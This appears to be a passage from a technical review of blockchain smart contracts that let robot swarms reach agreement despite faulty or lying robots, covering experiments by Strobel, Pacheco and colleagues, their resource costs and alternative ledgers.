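A report counts only once a robot has put it into a block and signed, or "sealed", the block. A robot that has sealed a block cannot seal any of the next ⌊N/2⌋ blocks, or 12 in a swarm of 24.

The approved robots also take turns, in a fixed order, as the preferred sealer of the next block. A block has a weight of 2 if the preferred robot seals it and 1 if another robot does. Blocks spread only when robots meet, so the preferred robot often hasn't received the latest block when its turn comes. As a result, other robots sealed most of the blocks in the experiments.

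When separated groups meet again, they keep the chain with the greatest total weight. Suppose one group has added four blocks, two of them from preferred sealers, for a weight of 6. Another has added five blocks, none from a preferred sealer, for a weight of 5. Both groups keep the first group's chain, although it is shorter.

The limit on how often a robot can seal a block also restricts small groups. In a swarm of 24, a group of ten that loses contact with the others can add at most ten blocks, while a group of 13 can continue indefinitely.

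This rule weakens the attack on proof-of-work from the previous section, in which five malicious robots stay together while 15 honest ones work in separate groups of three. Under proof-of-authority, the five can add only five blocks before they have to wait for honest robots to seal more. Their version of the chain could still outweigh that of each honest group, which can add only three blocks.

However, under this rule a large minority of failed robots can nearly stop the swarm, and half the swarm can stop it completely. If 12 of 24 robots break down or refuse to seal blocks, the other 12 soon have no robot allowed to seal the next one. No new reports, payments or announcements of agreement can then enter the record. The experiments did not test such attacks, because the Byzantine robots lied only about the floor.

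### Accuracy with up to nine Byzantine robots

Strobel and colleagues first tested swarms of 24 robots with zero, three, six or nine Byzantine robots that always reported 0% white, when the true share was 25%. They ran each setting five times with physical robots and 20 times in simulation. For comparison, they calculated the plain average of all the robots' own estimates after each run, without a blockchain or any filter.

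Without Byzantine robots, the contract was almost as accurate as the plain average, with a median error of 0.6 percentage points in both the physical and the simulated swarms, compared with 0.5 points for the average. With nine Byzantine robots, more than a third of the swarm, the contract's median error was below 2.2 points. The plain average's error rose roughly in proportion to the number of Byzantine robots. For example, if the honest robots all reported exactly 25%, nine reports of 0% would give the plain average an error of 9.4 points.

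The swarm took longer to agree when it had more Byzantine robots. These robots had fewer tokens to spend, and the contract rejected their reports, so the swarm collected fewer valid reports in a given time.

Strobel and colleagues measured the error in each run from the estimate of one robot, the last to receive the signal that the swarm had agreed. Averaging all the robots' estimates would have hidden disagreements between their copies of the record. This test is fairer than the 2020 comparison, which counted the Byzantine robots' own estimates against W-MSR.

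In one further set of simulations, each run had a new random arrangement of floor tiles. In two others, the Byzantine robots sent random reports, as robots with broken sensors might. These reports were either 0% or 100% in one set and any percentage in the other. The errors and convergence times were similar to those in the main experiment, so the contract also works when the Byzantine robots don't all send zeros.

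The match between physical and simulated robots matters because the experiments with more than 24 robots used only the simulator. Five physical runs per setting are too few to estimate how often rare failures occur, but they show that small moving robots can maintain the chain through brief, local contacts. A faulty battery connection could reset a robot's distance limit and let it exchange data beyond 10 centimetres, a problem the simulator alone would not have revealed.

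### Larger swarms and ten-hour runs

Strobel and colleagues next varied the number of robots, first by putting 8, 16 or 24 in the standard arena, and then by enlarging the arena in proportion to the swarm, up to 120 robots on about 18 square metres. When the swarm included Byzantine robots, they made up a quarter of it and always reported 0%.

| Test | Robots | Byzantine share | Median error with the contract | Median error of the plain average |
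|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard arena | 8, 16 or 24 | None | Below 1.0 point | Below 1.0 point |
| Standard arena | 8, 16 or 24 | 25% | Below 2.1 points | More than 6.5 points |
| Arena grows with the swarm | 8 to 120 | 25% | Below 3 points | No figure given |

In the standard arena, larger swarms agreed sooner. Their robots met more often, so blocks spread faster, and the contract received readings from more robots. Even the swarm of eight reached agreement, although its robots were out of contact most of the time and its chain often split into competing versions.

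When the arena grew with the swarm, larger swarms took somewhat longer, but the median time less than doubled between 8 and 120 robots. The delay came partly from stragglers, because a robot far from the others may receive the signal much later, and the run cannot end until it does. Larger swarms were slightly more accurate, and their results varied less from run to run.

Strobel and colleagues also ran one simulation for each swarm size in which the robots ignored the signal to stop and continued for 600 minutes. The estimate appeared after a short delay, because the robots first had to receive enough basic income to report. It began too low because of the false zeros, rose quickly towards 25%, and hardly changed after the first hour.

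In 20 simulations with 24 robots, the six Byzantine robots at first received a quarter of all payments, the same as their share of the swarm. As the basic income became rarer and refunds and bonuses made up more of the payments, the Byzantine robots' share fell towards zero. In a set of ten-hour runs, each Byzantine robot sent about five reports in the first hour, one in the second, and only one more in the following eight hours.

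The system also penalized some honest robots. In one run, two of them received far fewer tokens than the rest because they had sent inaccurate reports at the start, when they had sampled little of the floor. An honest robot that loses its stake early may have to wait for two more basic-income payments before it can report again, and by then those payments are far apart. Its lost stake goes to robots that were luckier with their first readings. The estimate stayed accurate because most honest robots kept reporting, but a swarm that depended on one particular robot's sensor would have to avoid excluding that robot in this way.

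A swarm could avoid some of these losses by waiting before the first report, as the discussion of W-MSR suggested, but that would delay the first estimate. The contract in these experiments did not require a wait, and the robots sent a report whenever they could pay for one.

### Was the rejection threshold 20 points or 10?

Strobel and colleagues give the rejection threshold as 0.2 (20 percentage points) in their description of the contract, the 16-robot example and the supplement. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, a 2026 paper from the same research group, gives the 2023 study's threshold as 0.1.

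The difference matters because the first round still has no filter, so false reports can pull the first estimate close enough to their own values that the contract also accepts them later.

The table below shows the effect each threshold would have immediately after the first round. It assumes that each of 24 robots sends one report, that honest robots report exactly 25%, and that Byzantine robots report 0%. This calculation does not come from either paper.

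| Byzantine robots | First estimate | With a 20-point threshold | With a 10-point threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.9% | Rejects only false reports | Rejects only false reports |
| 6 | 18.8% | Accepts all reports | Rejects only false reports |
| 9 | 15.6% | Accepts all reports | Rejects only false reports |
| 10 | 14.6% | Accepts all reports | Rejects all reports |

With nine Byzantine robots, the first estimate is (15 × 25 + 9 × 0) / 24 = 15.6%. A false report of 0% differs from this estimate by 15.6 points, so it passes a 20-point threshold but not a 10-point one. An honest report of 25% differs by 9.4 points and passes both. With the 20-point threshold, the contract would keep accepting and refunding the false reports, and the estimate would stay near 15.6%, no better than the plain average. However, the reported median error was below 2.2 points.

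The token payments also suggest a threshold below 20 points. With a 20-point threshold, the contract would accept the reports of six Byzantine robots, and they would earn about as much as the honest robots. But in the simulations, their share of the payments fell towards zero, with very little variation between runs. Each Byzantine robot sent seven reports, and the basic income can pay for at most six in ten hours, so each seems to have recovered about one stake. This is consistent with a contract that refunds everyone in the first round and then rejects the false reports.

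One experiment is harder to explain with a 10-point threshold. Nine Byzantine robots chose between 0% and 100% at random, yet Strobel and colleagues found errors similar to those when Byzantine robots always reported 0%. With random choices, at least five of the nine choose 100% in half of all first rounds. The first estimate is then at least 36.5%, so the contract would reject an honest report of exactly 25%. With a 20-point threshold, it would almost always accept that report. Because early honest readings vary, the contract could accept the highest ones and gradually correct its estimate even with a 10-point threshold, but this would probably not happen in every run.

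The main results therefore fit a 10-point threshold much better than a 20-point one, but this arithmetic cannot establish which value the robots used. Strobel and colleagues released data that could help settle the question, including the contract's estimate over time, the number of reports it received and the number left after filtering. The simulation code is also public, in a repository called *blockchain simulations*.

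If the threshold was 10 points, the contract would reject exact honest reports once ten robots were Byzantine, because those reports would fall 10.4 points from the first estimate. The experiments stopped at nine. Real reports vary, so the swarm might still recover with ten or eleven Byzantine robots, which would still be a minority, but its accuracy with nine doesn't guarantee that.

As in 2020, the underlying weakness is that the contract starts from an unfiltered mean. A median would be safer. The later Swarm Oracle design by Pacheco and colleagues instead clusters similar reports and requires a two-thirds majority of tokens before it accepts a value.

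### How much the experiments prove

The plain average is a weak baseline, since every false report affects it. The median of the same 24 estimates would be much harder to beat, but Strobel and colleagues did not compare against it. With nine reports of 0%, the median would lie between the third and fourth lowest honest estimates, which should be close to 25% by the end of a run.

The researchers considered W-MSR but left it out, partly because it had failed against Sybil attacks in 2020. That reason does not apply to the 2023 swarm, which had a fixed list of approved robots that W-MSR could have used to ignore invented identities. W-MSR would still have worked poorly with so few connections between robots, unless they stored the values they received as they moved.

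The experiments also do not separate the effect of the tokens from that of the filter. Once the contract rejects a false report, the report no longer affects the estimate, whether or not the sender loses 40 tokens. The stake does limit how many reports a Byzantine robot can submit in the first round and how many places it can take up in later ones. Measuring how much this helped would require runs with the same filter but free reports.

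Strobel and colleagues argue that a tamper-proof system among robots that do not trust one another needs signatures, a consensus protocol, a shared database and, if it runs programs, smart contracts. The experiments show that this combination works, but they did not test a simpler system without one of these parts. Unlike a median alone, the blockchain provides a signed history of the mission that investigators can recover from any one robot. It also lets the swarm determine when it has agreed, without an observer who knows which robots are honest.

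The Byzantine robots in these tests sent constant or random values and did not adapt to the contract, although every robot could see the contract's threshold and current estimate. Strobel and colleagues concede that smarter robots could slowly shift the estimate by sending reports just inside the threshold. The 2026 paper tests this attack.

As a possible defence, they propose that each robot first send only a hash of its report, then reveal the number after the contract has received enough hashes. The contract would check the number against the hash, so the robot could not change it. This would stop a liar from copying other reports in the same round, but a liar that could read the previous round's estimate could still aim for the edge of the threshold.

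A robot could also behave honestly for a while, save its tokens and then begin to lie. Strobel and colleagues argue that the saved tokens would help it little, because the contract would still reject any report far from the estimate. To have a lasting effect, the robot would again have to keep its reports within the threshold.

The floor never changed during a run either, so the experiments did not test whether the contract could recover from a sudden change, a weakness already noted in 2020. Strobel and colleagues suggest that a contract for a changing environment could discard old reports or detect shifts in the robots' estimates.

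No robot joined or left during the experiments, and a swarm that admits newcomers would need another defence against Sybil attacks. In the 2023 paper, Strobel and colleagues outline a vouching system but do not test it. Approved robots would lend tokens to a newcomer and receive a share of its rewards. If the newcomer lied, it would lose the borrowed tokens, so its sponsors would have a reason to choose carefully. A newcomer could not seal blocks or claim the basic income at first.

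A majority of Byzantine robots defeats the system even if membership is fixed. In a swarm of 24, 13 colluding robots can seal every block, leave out honest reports and vote to remove honest robots from the approved list. A swarm that has split into groups may be easier to attack, since malicious robots can gain a temporary advantage by outnumbering only the honest robots they can reach. Strobel and colleagues suggest that faster robots, such as drones, could carry blocks between groups.

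## What a blockchain costs a small robot

In the 2023 experiments, every robot stored a full copy of the blockchain, checked each new block and ran the smart contract while driving and reading the floor. A robot running W-MSR does almost none of this extra work. Whether the blockchain's added protection is worthwhile depends partly on how much of a small robot's processor, memory, storage, bandwidth and time it uses.

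*Real-time Coordination of a Foraging Robot Swarm using Blockchain Smart Contracts* (Pacheco, Strobel and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2020 experiment as the first to run a blockchain on a swarm of real robots. Five to ten small robots called Pi-pucks moved over a floor one metre square and exchanged blocks through an ad-hoc Wi-Fi network, in which robots forward one another's data and need no router. The blockchain grew in proportion to the running time, and faster with more robots. Later experiments with the same type of robot measured the blockchain's demands on the robots in more detail.

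### Processor, memory, storage and bandwidth

The computer on a Pi-puck is a Raspberry Pi Zero W with a 1-gigahertz processor, 512 MB of memory and a 16 GB storage card. Strobel and colleagues ran the Ethereum software on eight of these robots for an hour and compared them with robots running a controller without it. They measured storage and bandwidth in a simulated swarm of 120 robots.

| Resource | Without the blockchain | With the blockchain | Robots | Running time |
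|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | 5.3% on average | 31.3% on average | 8 Pi-pucks | 60 minutes |
| Memory | 24.7% on average | 35.0% at the start, 40.5% at the end | 8 Pi-pucks | 60 minutes |
| Memory, long run | Not measured | Rises to 45% by 180 minutes, then stays level | Simulated, 512 MB each | 600 minutes |
| Storage | None | 73.6 MB | 120 simulated | 600 minutes |
| Data sent by each robot | None | 72.5 MB, or 2.11 KB per second on average | 120 simulated | 600 minutes |

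The blockchain took about a quarter of the processor's time and, after an hour, about 80 MB of memory. Memory use levels off because Ethereum keeps only a limited number of recent blocks in memory. A Pi-puck can spare this much, but a robot whose microcontroller has less than a megabyte of memory could not run the software.

Strobel and colleagues call the processor and memory test preliminary. It used only eight robots, and a larger swarm produces more transactions for each robot to check. Reading one floor colour per second also leaves most of the processor free. The Swarm Oracle experiments by Pacheco and colleagues were more demanding because their 12 Pi-pucks also had to process camera images. The robots logged their resource use every 10 seconds for a total of 22 hours and 32 minutes, and it stayed within the hardware's limits.

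There is less evidence on battery drain. Strobel and colleagues argue that proof-of-authority uses much less energy than proof-of-work, but they do not report how much sooner a robot needs recharging when it runs the blockchain.

At 73.6 MB per ten hours, an empty 16 GB card would take about 90 days to fill. In practice it would fill sooner, because the operating system needs space and honest robots report more often as they accumulate tokens. Under the token rules, they would report about 60% more often after three months than after ten hours. Strobel and colleagues' estimate of several weeks is safer. The database also reorganizes its files periodically, which can temporarily increase its folder to about 120 MB.

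Every robot stores every other robot's reports, so the storage each one needs grows with the swarm. If the growth stayed linear, a swarm of 1,000 would fill the same card in about 11 days. Robots can delete old blocks to free space, as Pacheco and colleagues suggest for Swarm Oracle, but investigators could then no longer recover the mission's full history from a single robot.

Bandwidth is the smallest of these demands on a Pi-puck. While a robot was in contact with others, it sent an average of 4.97 KB per second, and the traffic used less than 1% of the Wi-Fi module's capacity. Over ten hours, each robot sent about as much data as the finished record contained. Bandwidth could matter on a slower radio, since 4.97 KB per second would fill a 40-kilobit-per-second link. The simulation also assumed no packet loss, whereas real radios have to resend some packets.

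### How old a decision is when it arrives

A report that arrives at a random moment between two blocks waits half the block time on average before a robot puts it into a block. Delivering that block to the other robots adds a delay that depends on how often robots meet.

Pacheco and colleagues measured this delivery delay in the Swarm Oracle experiments and in the simulated foraging swarm. In Swarm Oracle, a block took 5.52 seconds on average to reach another robot, and more than 90% of deliveries took less than 10 seconds. In the foraging swarm, most blocks arrived within 2 seconds. Those robots had a communication range of 30 centimetres, twice the range in Swarm Oracle.

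The table adds the average wait for a block to the delivery time. Its last column gives the time until more than half the swarm has sealed a block, starting with the block that contains the report. In a swarm of 24, this takes 13 successive blocks because of the limit on how often a robot can seal. The last two columns are calculated from the block times, not taken from the papers.

| Experiment | Minimum block time | Average age of a report on arrival | Time until a majority has sealed |
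|---|---|---|---|
| Token economy, 24 Pi-pucks | 15 s | 7.5 s plus delivery | 3 min 15 s |
| Swarm Oracle, 12 Pi-pucks | 10 s | About 10.5 s | 1 min 10 s |
| Foraging, 25 simulated robots | 2 s | Up to 3 s for most | 26 s |

These estimates are low because a report must also reach the robot that seals the next block. Waiting for a majority is safer than acting on the latest block, but it does not make the report permanent, because a heavier branch may replace the one that contains it.

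A robot driving at 5 centimetres per second travels about half a metre in 10.5 seconds, so it cannot wait that long for the blockchain before avoiding an obstacle. The delay matters much less when the robots estimate something that does not change. In simulations of Swarm Oracle with four attackers, an agreement took 3.7 to 6 minutes on average, and the robots had to drive to the coloured landmarks before they could report on them.

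The delay affected the foraging robots more directly, because each had to wait for a block before it could deposit an item. With a 15-second block time, a robot would wait at least 7.5 seconds on average at every deposit, compared with 1 second at the chosen setting. Strobel and colleagues suggest leaving urgent decisions to the individual robots and using the contract only for decisions that need protection from robots that send false information.

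### Block time, forks and separated groups

Shortening the block time reduces the delay but gives blocks less time to spread. Suppose block 101 is due and robot A seals it. Robot B is out of range, so it seals its own block 101. If the two robots meet before block 102 is due, they can settle on one version, discarding only one block. Otherwise, both branches grow, and the swarm later has to discard more blocks.

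In proof-of-authority, robots that are out of turn can wait a little longer before sealing a block, which gives the robot whose turn it is a head start. This helps only if that robot's block reaches the others during the extra wait.

Forks were common in Swarm Oracle even with a 10-second block time. The robots produced 20,002 different blocks in 22 hours and 32 minutes, but at one block every 10 seconds, the final chains could have contained only about 8,100. If both figures cover the same running time, nearly 60% of the blocks ended up on abandoned branches. The robots logged 157,561 deliveries, so a block reached about eight of the other 11 robots on average. The mean delay of 5.52 seconds includes only completed deliveries.

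A shorter block time also means more blocks to send, check and store. A chain gains at most 5,760 blocks per day with a 15-second block time and 43,200 with a 2-second one. Pacheco and colleagues therefore set the block time in both Swarm Oracle and the foraging study close to the time most deliveries took. A swarm with a shorter radio range or fewer robots per square metre would need a longer block time.

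Delays can also weaken security. According to Pacheco and colleagues, proof-of-authority works with just under half of the robots Byzantine if all the robots are perfectly synchronized, but with only about a third if they are not. In a swarm of 24, that lowers the limit from 11 Byzantine robots to about eight. The token economy's contract might still filter out nine false reports in every round, but nine robots that also attacked block sealing could be too many.

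At any practical block time, a small group cut off from the swarm for several minutes will run out of blocks it is allowed to seal, and a shorter block time makes this happen sooner. If ten robots are cut off from a swarm of 24, the sealing rule allows them ten blocks before they must wait for the rest of the swarm. Sealing those blocks takes at least two and a half minutes with a 15-second block time, but may take 20 seconds with a 2-second block time.

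When the groups meet again, the contract processes the transactions from the discarded branch in a new order, which can change its output. A robot in the smaller group may already have started a task that the contract now assigns to another robot.

The robots could avoid long separations by gathering periodically instead of wandering at random. Strobel and colleagues also propose "proof-of-dissemination", a rule that would reward the robots that meet the most others and so help spread blocks. They did not test it, and two colluding robots might be able to earn rewards by reporting meetings that never happened.

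### Adding robots to reduce the delay

Adding robots to a swarm can also speed up delivery, which was faster in the larger swarms in the token economy's standard arena. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* cites recent work in which open swarms, which robots can join or leave during a mission, regulated the blockchain's delay this way. More robots can join if blocks spread too slowly, and those no longer needed can leave.

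The benefit comes from density, so it disappears if the arena grows in proportion to the swarm. Extra robots also get in one another's way, add to the record that every robot must store, and raise the number of seals needed for a majority. With a 15-second block time, a majority of eight robots needs at least 75 seconds to seal, and a majority of 120 needs more than 15 minutes. Open membership also makes it easier for an attacker to add its own robots.

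### Ledgers built for separation

After a fork, a conventional blockchain discards all but one branch, while a ledger based on a directed acyclic graph (DAG) can keep several. Each new entry in a DAG points back to one or more earlier entries, and the links never form a loop. If two groups of robots have added entries while apart, a later entry can join the branches by pointing to the latest entries from both groups.

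SwarmDAG, designed for robot swarms, uses a ledger based on a directed acyclic graph (DAG). Another project combines IOTA, also a DAG-based ledger, with ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots. Both aim to keep working when the network splits. Strobel and colleagues point out that robots in DAG-based systems do not all need identical copies of the record, so they do not all have to run every contract.

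Joining branches is easy if the order of entries does not matter. For example, two groups could pool their temperature readings and take the median. Joining token records is harder, because a robot with 40 tokens could stake them in one group and then stake the same 40 in the other. The joined record would contain both stakes, and the swarm would need a rule for cancelling one of them, along with anything that depended on it. A DAG therefore postpones some disagreements that a blockchain settles by discarding a branch.

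Permissioned ledgers use less of a robot's resources because they accept blocks only from approved members, as the Pi-pucks' proof-of-authority version of Ethereum does. Researchers have also run Hyperledger, a family of permissioned ledgers, on robots with ROS 2. But with any permissioned ledger, someone must decide who may grant permission, which is difficult if the robots belong to different owners.

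Pacheco and colleagues argue in the Swarm Oracle paper that DAGs and the accusation-based blocklists of Wardega and colleagues lack the security and convergence guarantees of blockchains, and that the other advantages of these alternatives remain unproven in practice. They present no side-by-side measurements of cost or delay. A fair test would run each system on the same robots, separated into groups for the same length of time.

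A robot would do the least work if other computers maintained the blockchain. Some researchers have built such systems, but according to the foraging paper, they amount to external control. A robot that lost contact with those computers could not get a decision from the contract.

### Toychain

Ethereum also slows down research. It runs in real time, so simulating a ten-hour mission takes ten hours. *Toychain* (Pacheco, Strobel and colleagues, 2024) describes a small blockchain written in Python that follows the simulator's clock instead. If the simulator runs ten times faster than real time, Toychain produces blocks ten times faster. Researchers can also write contracts in Python and replace the rule for adding blocks without modifying Ethereum.

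In Toychain, a robot checks whether another robot has a different version of the record by asking for the hash of its latest block and the total weight of its chain. If the hashes match, they exchange nothing more. If the other robot has a heavier chain, the first sends the hashes of its own last five blocks so that the other can look for the point where the chains split. The first robot goes back five blocks at a time until they find a shared block, then copies all the later blocks from the other robot. Two robots exchange very little if they were together recently, and more if they have been apart for a long time.

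Other simplifications reduce the robots' work but weaken security. Each block can include the contract's state, meaning its current balances and other values. An optional setting lets robots copy this state from one another instead of calculating it themselves. An attacker could then supply a false state that the others would accept. The transaction fields that Pacheco and colleagues list include the sender's address but no signature. If transactions are unsigned, a robot could send a false report under another robot's address.

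Pacheco and colleagues say that Toychain can also run on real robots with Wi-Fi, so researchers would not have to switch to Ethereum for physical tests. As described, it is better suited to experiments, where researchers control how every robot misbehaves, than to missions with real attackers. Processor measurements made with the copying option on would also underestimate the processing needed by a blockchain whose robots check every result.

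### What W-MSR costs by comparison

In each round, a W-MSR robot sends one number and sorts the few it receives. If it sent an eight-byte number once per second, it would transmit 8 bytes per second, excluding packet overhead. That is about 1/260 of the average in the simulated blockchain swarm of 120 robots. Values from 22 neighbours would take up only 176 bytes of memory, and the robot could overwrite them in the next round. These figures are calculated from the W-MSR rule, not measured on a Pi-puck.

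The robot can use each value immediately, without waiting for a block. The swarm may still need many rounds to agree, and W-MSR does not signal when agreement is reached. It also keeps no record of who sent what and cannot detect fake identities. Signing messages with approved keys would solve the identity problem with little overhead. A typical signature is about 64 bytes, so the messages would be nine times as large but still small.

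W-MSR, however, restricts where the robots can go. Against seven Byzantine robots in a swarm of 24, it needs each robot to have at least 15 neighbours, whereas the Pi-pucks in the token economy managed with fewer than one on average by storing reports and passing them on. A swarm that saves on processors by using W-MSR may therefore have to spend more on radios or stay close together.

### Is a full blockchain necessary?

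Strobel and colleagues defend the overhead by arguing that a tamper-proof swarm needs all four components of its blockchain. Signatures let robots prove who sent a message, the consensus protocol settles conflicts between versions of the record, the shared database provides a reliable history, and smart contracts ensure that the robots agree on the result of a program.

The only source cited for the claim that this set is minimal is a 2017 overview of blockchain technology for businesses. The four components are also not unique to blockchains. Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance, a 1999 protocol for replicated servers, already combined authenticated messages, an agreed order of requests, and copies of a program that all produce the same result. It needs no chain of blocks, and its servers can delete old messages once enough servers have confirmed a checkpoint. So even if a swarm needs all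 four components, it may not need Ethereum.

The older protocol stops making progress unless more than two thirds of the servers can exchange messages, which is a serious weakness in a sparse swarm. Proof-of-authority lets small groups continue for a while and reconciles their records later. In the swarm of eight Pi-pucks, where a robot usually had no connection, this difference probably mattered more than the extra load on the processor.

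A second objection is that some tasks do not require a tamper-proof history. To estimate the share of white tiles, the robots could use the median of signed reports, the method missing from the 2020 comparison. Each robot would store only the latest report from every other robot. With 120 robots and 100 bytes per report, this would take 12 KB and would not grow with time. If a liar signed two different values for the same round, any robot that received both could prove it.

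Tokens make this simpler design inadequate. In the Swarm Oracle paper, Pacheco and colleagues concede that a blockchain is "not strictly necessary", but they need to order reports, track tokens, stop robots from spending the same token twice and ensure that every robot runs the same rules correctly. Existing blockchain software does all of this, so they do not have to design and test a new protocol. Most of these requirements come from the decision to use tokens, and a swarm with a fixed list of members may be able to protect a simple estimate without tokens.

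## Contracts for foraging, mapping and reporting to outside blockchains

In the collective sensing task, no robot can check another's estimate, so a contract can only compare the reports. A claim about a particular place is easier to test, since a second robot can drive there and look. Zhao, Pacheco and colleagues built a contract around such visits in *A Generic Framework for Byzantine-tolerant Consensus Achievement in Robot Swarms* (2023). The contract works with any observation, such as a position or a colour, for which a programmer can define a distance between two reports.

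### Sending other robots to look

In their test task, robots search a square arena with 1.5-metre sides for food sources at unknown positions. Each report contains an estimated position, a yes-or-no vote on whether a food source is there, and a deposit of one third of the robot's tokens. The contract handles reports in three stages:

1. **Proposition.** If the reported position is far from every existing group of reports, the contract opens a new proposal. Otherwise it adds the report to the nearest group.
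2. **Verification.** Other robots read the list of open proposals, pick one at random, drive there and report what they find. Each robot can report only once on a proposal.
3. **Confirmation.** When a proposal has collected two thirds of the deposits that the whole swarm could place on it, the contract counts the votes, weighted by deposit. If "yes" wins, the average position from the supporting reports enters the shared record.

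Robots on the winning side get their deposits back and share the losers' deposits equally. Zhao and colleagues chose equal shares because dividing the money in proportion to each winner's deposit would keep making the richest robots richer.

In simulations of 15 robots, up to five were malicious and reported a food source that did not exist. Under the contract, the error in the agreed position did not grow with the number of malicious robots, whereas it did under linear averaging and a version of W-MSR. However, W-MSR's guarantee covers five malicious robots only if each robot has at least ten neighbours. The contract required more measurements than the 10 to 15 the swarm took to agree under the other two methods, because robots had to visit the positions in both true and false proposals.

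In a second simulation, 14 robots had faults of increasing severity and one was malicious. The malicious robot gradually lost all its tokens, and the robots with the mildest faults gained the most. Zhao and colleagues suggest that token balances can therefore distinguish faulty robots from malicious ones. The balances did distinguish an attacker that lied in every report, but one that lied only occasionally could have a balance similar to that of a robot with a poor sensor.

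### Buying and selling directions

*A blockchain-based information market to incentivise cooperation in swarms of self-interested robots* considers robots with different owners, which have no reason to help one another for free. In its simulations, 25 robots carry items from a food site to a nest without satellite positioning. Each robot remembers the direction and distance to both sites, but small errors in measuring its own movement build up until it gets lost. It can correct these errors by taking directions from a robot that has visited the site more recently.

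The buyer averages the new directions with its own and gives more weight to the more recent set. If the buyer last saw the food site 300 steps ago and the seller saw it 100 steps ago, the seller's directions get three quarters of the weight. With 25 honest robots, the median robot completed 20 round trips in 15,000 steps.

A single lying robot halved the number of items the other robots collected. It rotated every direction it sold by 90 degrees, which sent buyers away from the line of robots travelling between the two sites. The liar kept the correct directions for itself and collected more items than the others did on average.

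The study first made individual robots sceptical, so that each used new directions only if they roughly matched its own or if two different robots gave it similar ones. When one robot lied, sceptical robots collected almost twice as much as trusting ones. They collected less than trusting ones when no robot lied, because a lost robot had to wait for a second robot to confirm any directions it received.

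The second defence is a payment rule in a smart contract. A seller first announces only how old its information is. If the buyer accepts, both robots sign an agreement, and the seller then reveals the directions and records the sale on the blockchain. The seller receives no money until the buyer delivers an item to the nest. The buyer then gets half the reward, and the contract divides the other half among the robots that sold it directions during that trip. Sellers whose directions lie within 30 degrees of many others receive larger shares.

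Suppose a delivery earns 1 token and the robot bought directions to the food site from four sellers, one of whom lied. Each honest sale matches three sales, counting itself, and the false one matches only itself. The honest sellers get 0.15 tokens each, and the liar still gets 0.05.

The study therefore added a stake of 0.04 tokens per sale, which goes into the pot that the sellers share. In the same example, the liar's profit falls to about 0.03 tokens. If there had been 19 honest sales and one false one, the liar would have lost nearly its whole stake. Lying thus becomes unprofitable only when buyers consult enough honest sellers. (These sums follow from the payment rules and are not results from the simulations.)

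In the simulations, stakes widened the gap in wealth between honest robots and liars, although liars still earned something by carrying items themselves. Payments and stakes brought no visible benefit beyond individual scepticism when only one of the 25 robots lied. With three liars, which could sometimes confirm one another's false directions, the swarm collected significantly more when it combined payments and stakes with scepticism.

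The fixed 30-degree limit is the main weakness. A lying robot that rotates its directions by less than that earns as much as an honest seller and still leads some robots astray. The market also tended to leave honest robots poorer when they made larger errors in measuring their own movement. The simulations left out collisions and obstacles, and used a shared database instead of a blockchain.

### Shared lists and shared maps

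The foraging contract that Pacheco and colleagues tested in 2022 coordinates robots that all work for the same swarm. Scouts report the position, quality and remaining contents of each resource patch. The contract combines these reports into one list and assigns each available robot to the best patch with room for another forager. A robot that searches its assigned patch for ten seconds without finding anything reports the patch as depleted.

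In simulations with 25 robots, this coordination helped the swarm collect more and use less energy. The experiment tested coordination, not resistance to attack. The contract adds or updates a patch after a single report, so one robot that sends false reports could direct foragers to an empty spot or make them abandon a full one.

Mapping gives robots another way to check each other's claims. In Swarm-SLAM, robots map an unknown area while working out their own positions. Two robots that have seen the same scene can calculate where they were relative to each other. This link, called a loop closure, joins their partial maps, and a false one distorts the combined map.

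In *Byzantine Fault Detection in Swarm-SLAM Using Blockchain and Geometric Constraints*, Moroncelli, Pacheco and colleagues (2024) check loop closures in threes. If robot A was 3 metres west of robot B, and B was 4 metres south of robot C, then C must have been 3 metres east and 4 metres north of A. The contract accepts three loop closures from three different robots if their displacements form a closed triangle within a small tolerance. If they do not, it cannot identify which robot was wrong, so it holds the deposits of all three until another triangle confirms their claims.

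Moroncelli and colleagues simulated eight robots for 40 minutes in a 20 by 22 metre area. The Byzantine robots added 10 metres to both coordinates of every loop closure they sent. A single Byzantine robot caused large errors in ordinary Swarm-SLAM, but with the contract the error stayed near zero even when five of the eight were Byzantine.

The system could withstand a Byzantine majority only because the Byzantine robots did not coordinate their errors. Three honest robots can form a valid triangle, and errors of 10 metres in the same direction never cancel. If one attacker had added 10 metres and another had subtracted 10, their triangle with an honest robot would have closed. The contract can require several triangles with different robots before it accepts a loop closure, but this takes longer. Even with one triangle and no Byzantine robots, the swarm validated fewer than half of its loop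 closures in 40 minutes. The contract also does not protect the last step, in which one robot combines all the links into a map and could falsify the result.

### Facts for outside blockchains

Every computer in a public blockchain network such as Ethereum can verify a payment by repeating the calculation, but the network cannot calculate whether a forest has burned down. A smart contract that pays landowners to preserve a forest therefore needs an outside source of data on the forest, which blockchain developers call an oracle. The oracle problem is that if one agency supplies the data, the payments are only as reliable as that agency, however secure the blockchain is.

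Existing services such as Chainlink combine data from several online sources. In Swarm Oracle, Pacheco and colleagues propose sending robots to measure the physical world directly. The robots would belong to several owners with different interests, so that no single owner could decide the answer. The robots would agree on a result on their own blockchain and publish only that result on a public one, which would save transaction fees and let them work without an internet connection.

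Pacheco and colleagues call the system "trustless", but it works only if no group of colluding owners controls more than a third of the voting power. In a swarm of 12, deposits from eight robots are enough for a decision, so a landowner who supplied five of the 12 could outvote the other three in a group of eight. Users of the data must therefore still trust whoever decides which robots may take part.

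### How the robots agree on a colour

The experiments used 12 Pi-pucks and three coloured landmarks. Markers identified the red landmark as valuable and the green and blue ones as not valuable, but the robots could read the markers only from about 10 centimetres away. The swarm had to report the colour of the valuable landmark as three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The robots' cheap cameras registered the same colour differently, and the lighting varied.

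The contract follows Zhao and colleagues' method but groups reports by colour instead of position. Robots vote on whether a landmark is valuable and deposit a fixed share of their reputation tokens, usually a third, which allows three open proposals at a time.

If the contract groups only very similar colours, it splits reports about one landmark between several proposals and takes longer to decide. Grouping colours too loosely may combine reports about different landmarks. Pacheco and colleagues tried four distance limits for grouping and chose 60. The greatest possible distance is about 442 if each colour value runs from 0 to 255.

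With equal balances, the two-thirds rule requires eight reports. Four attackers cannot stop the swarm by refusing to report if the other eight robots all report. If the attackers lie instead, they can supply half of the eight reports, but not a majority. A threshold of nine would let four silent attackers block every decision, and a threshold of seven would let four liars outvote three honest robots.

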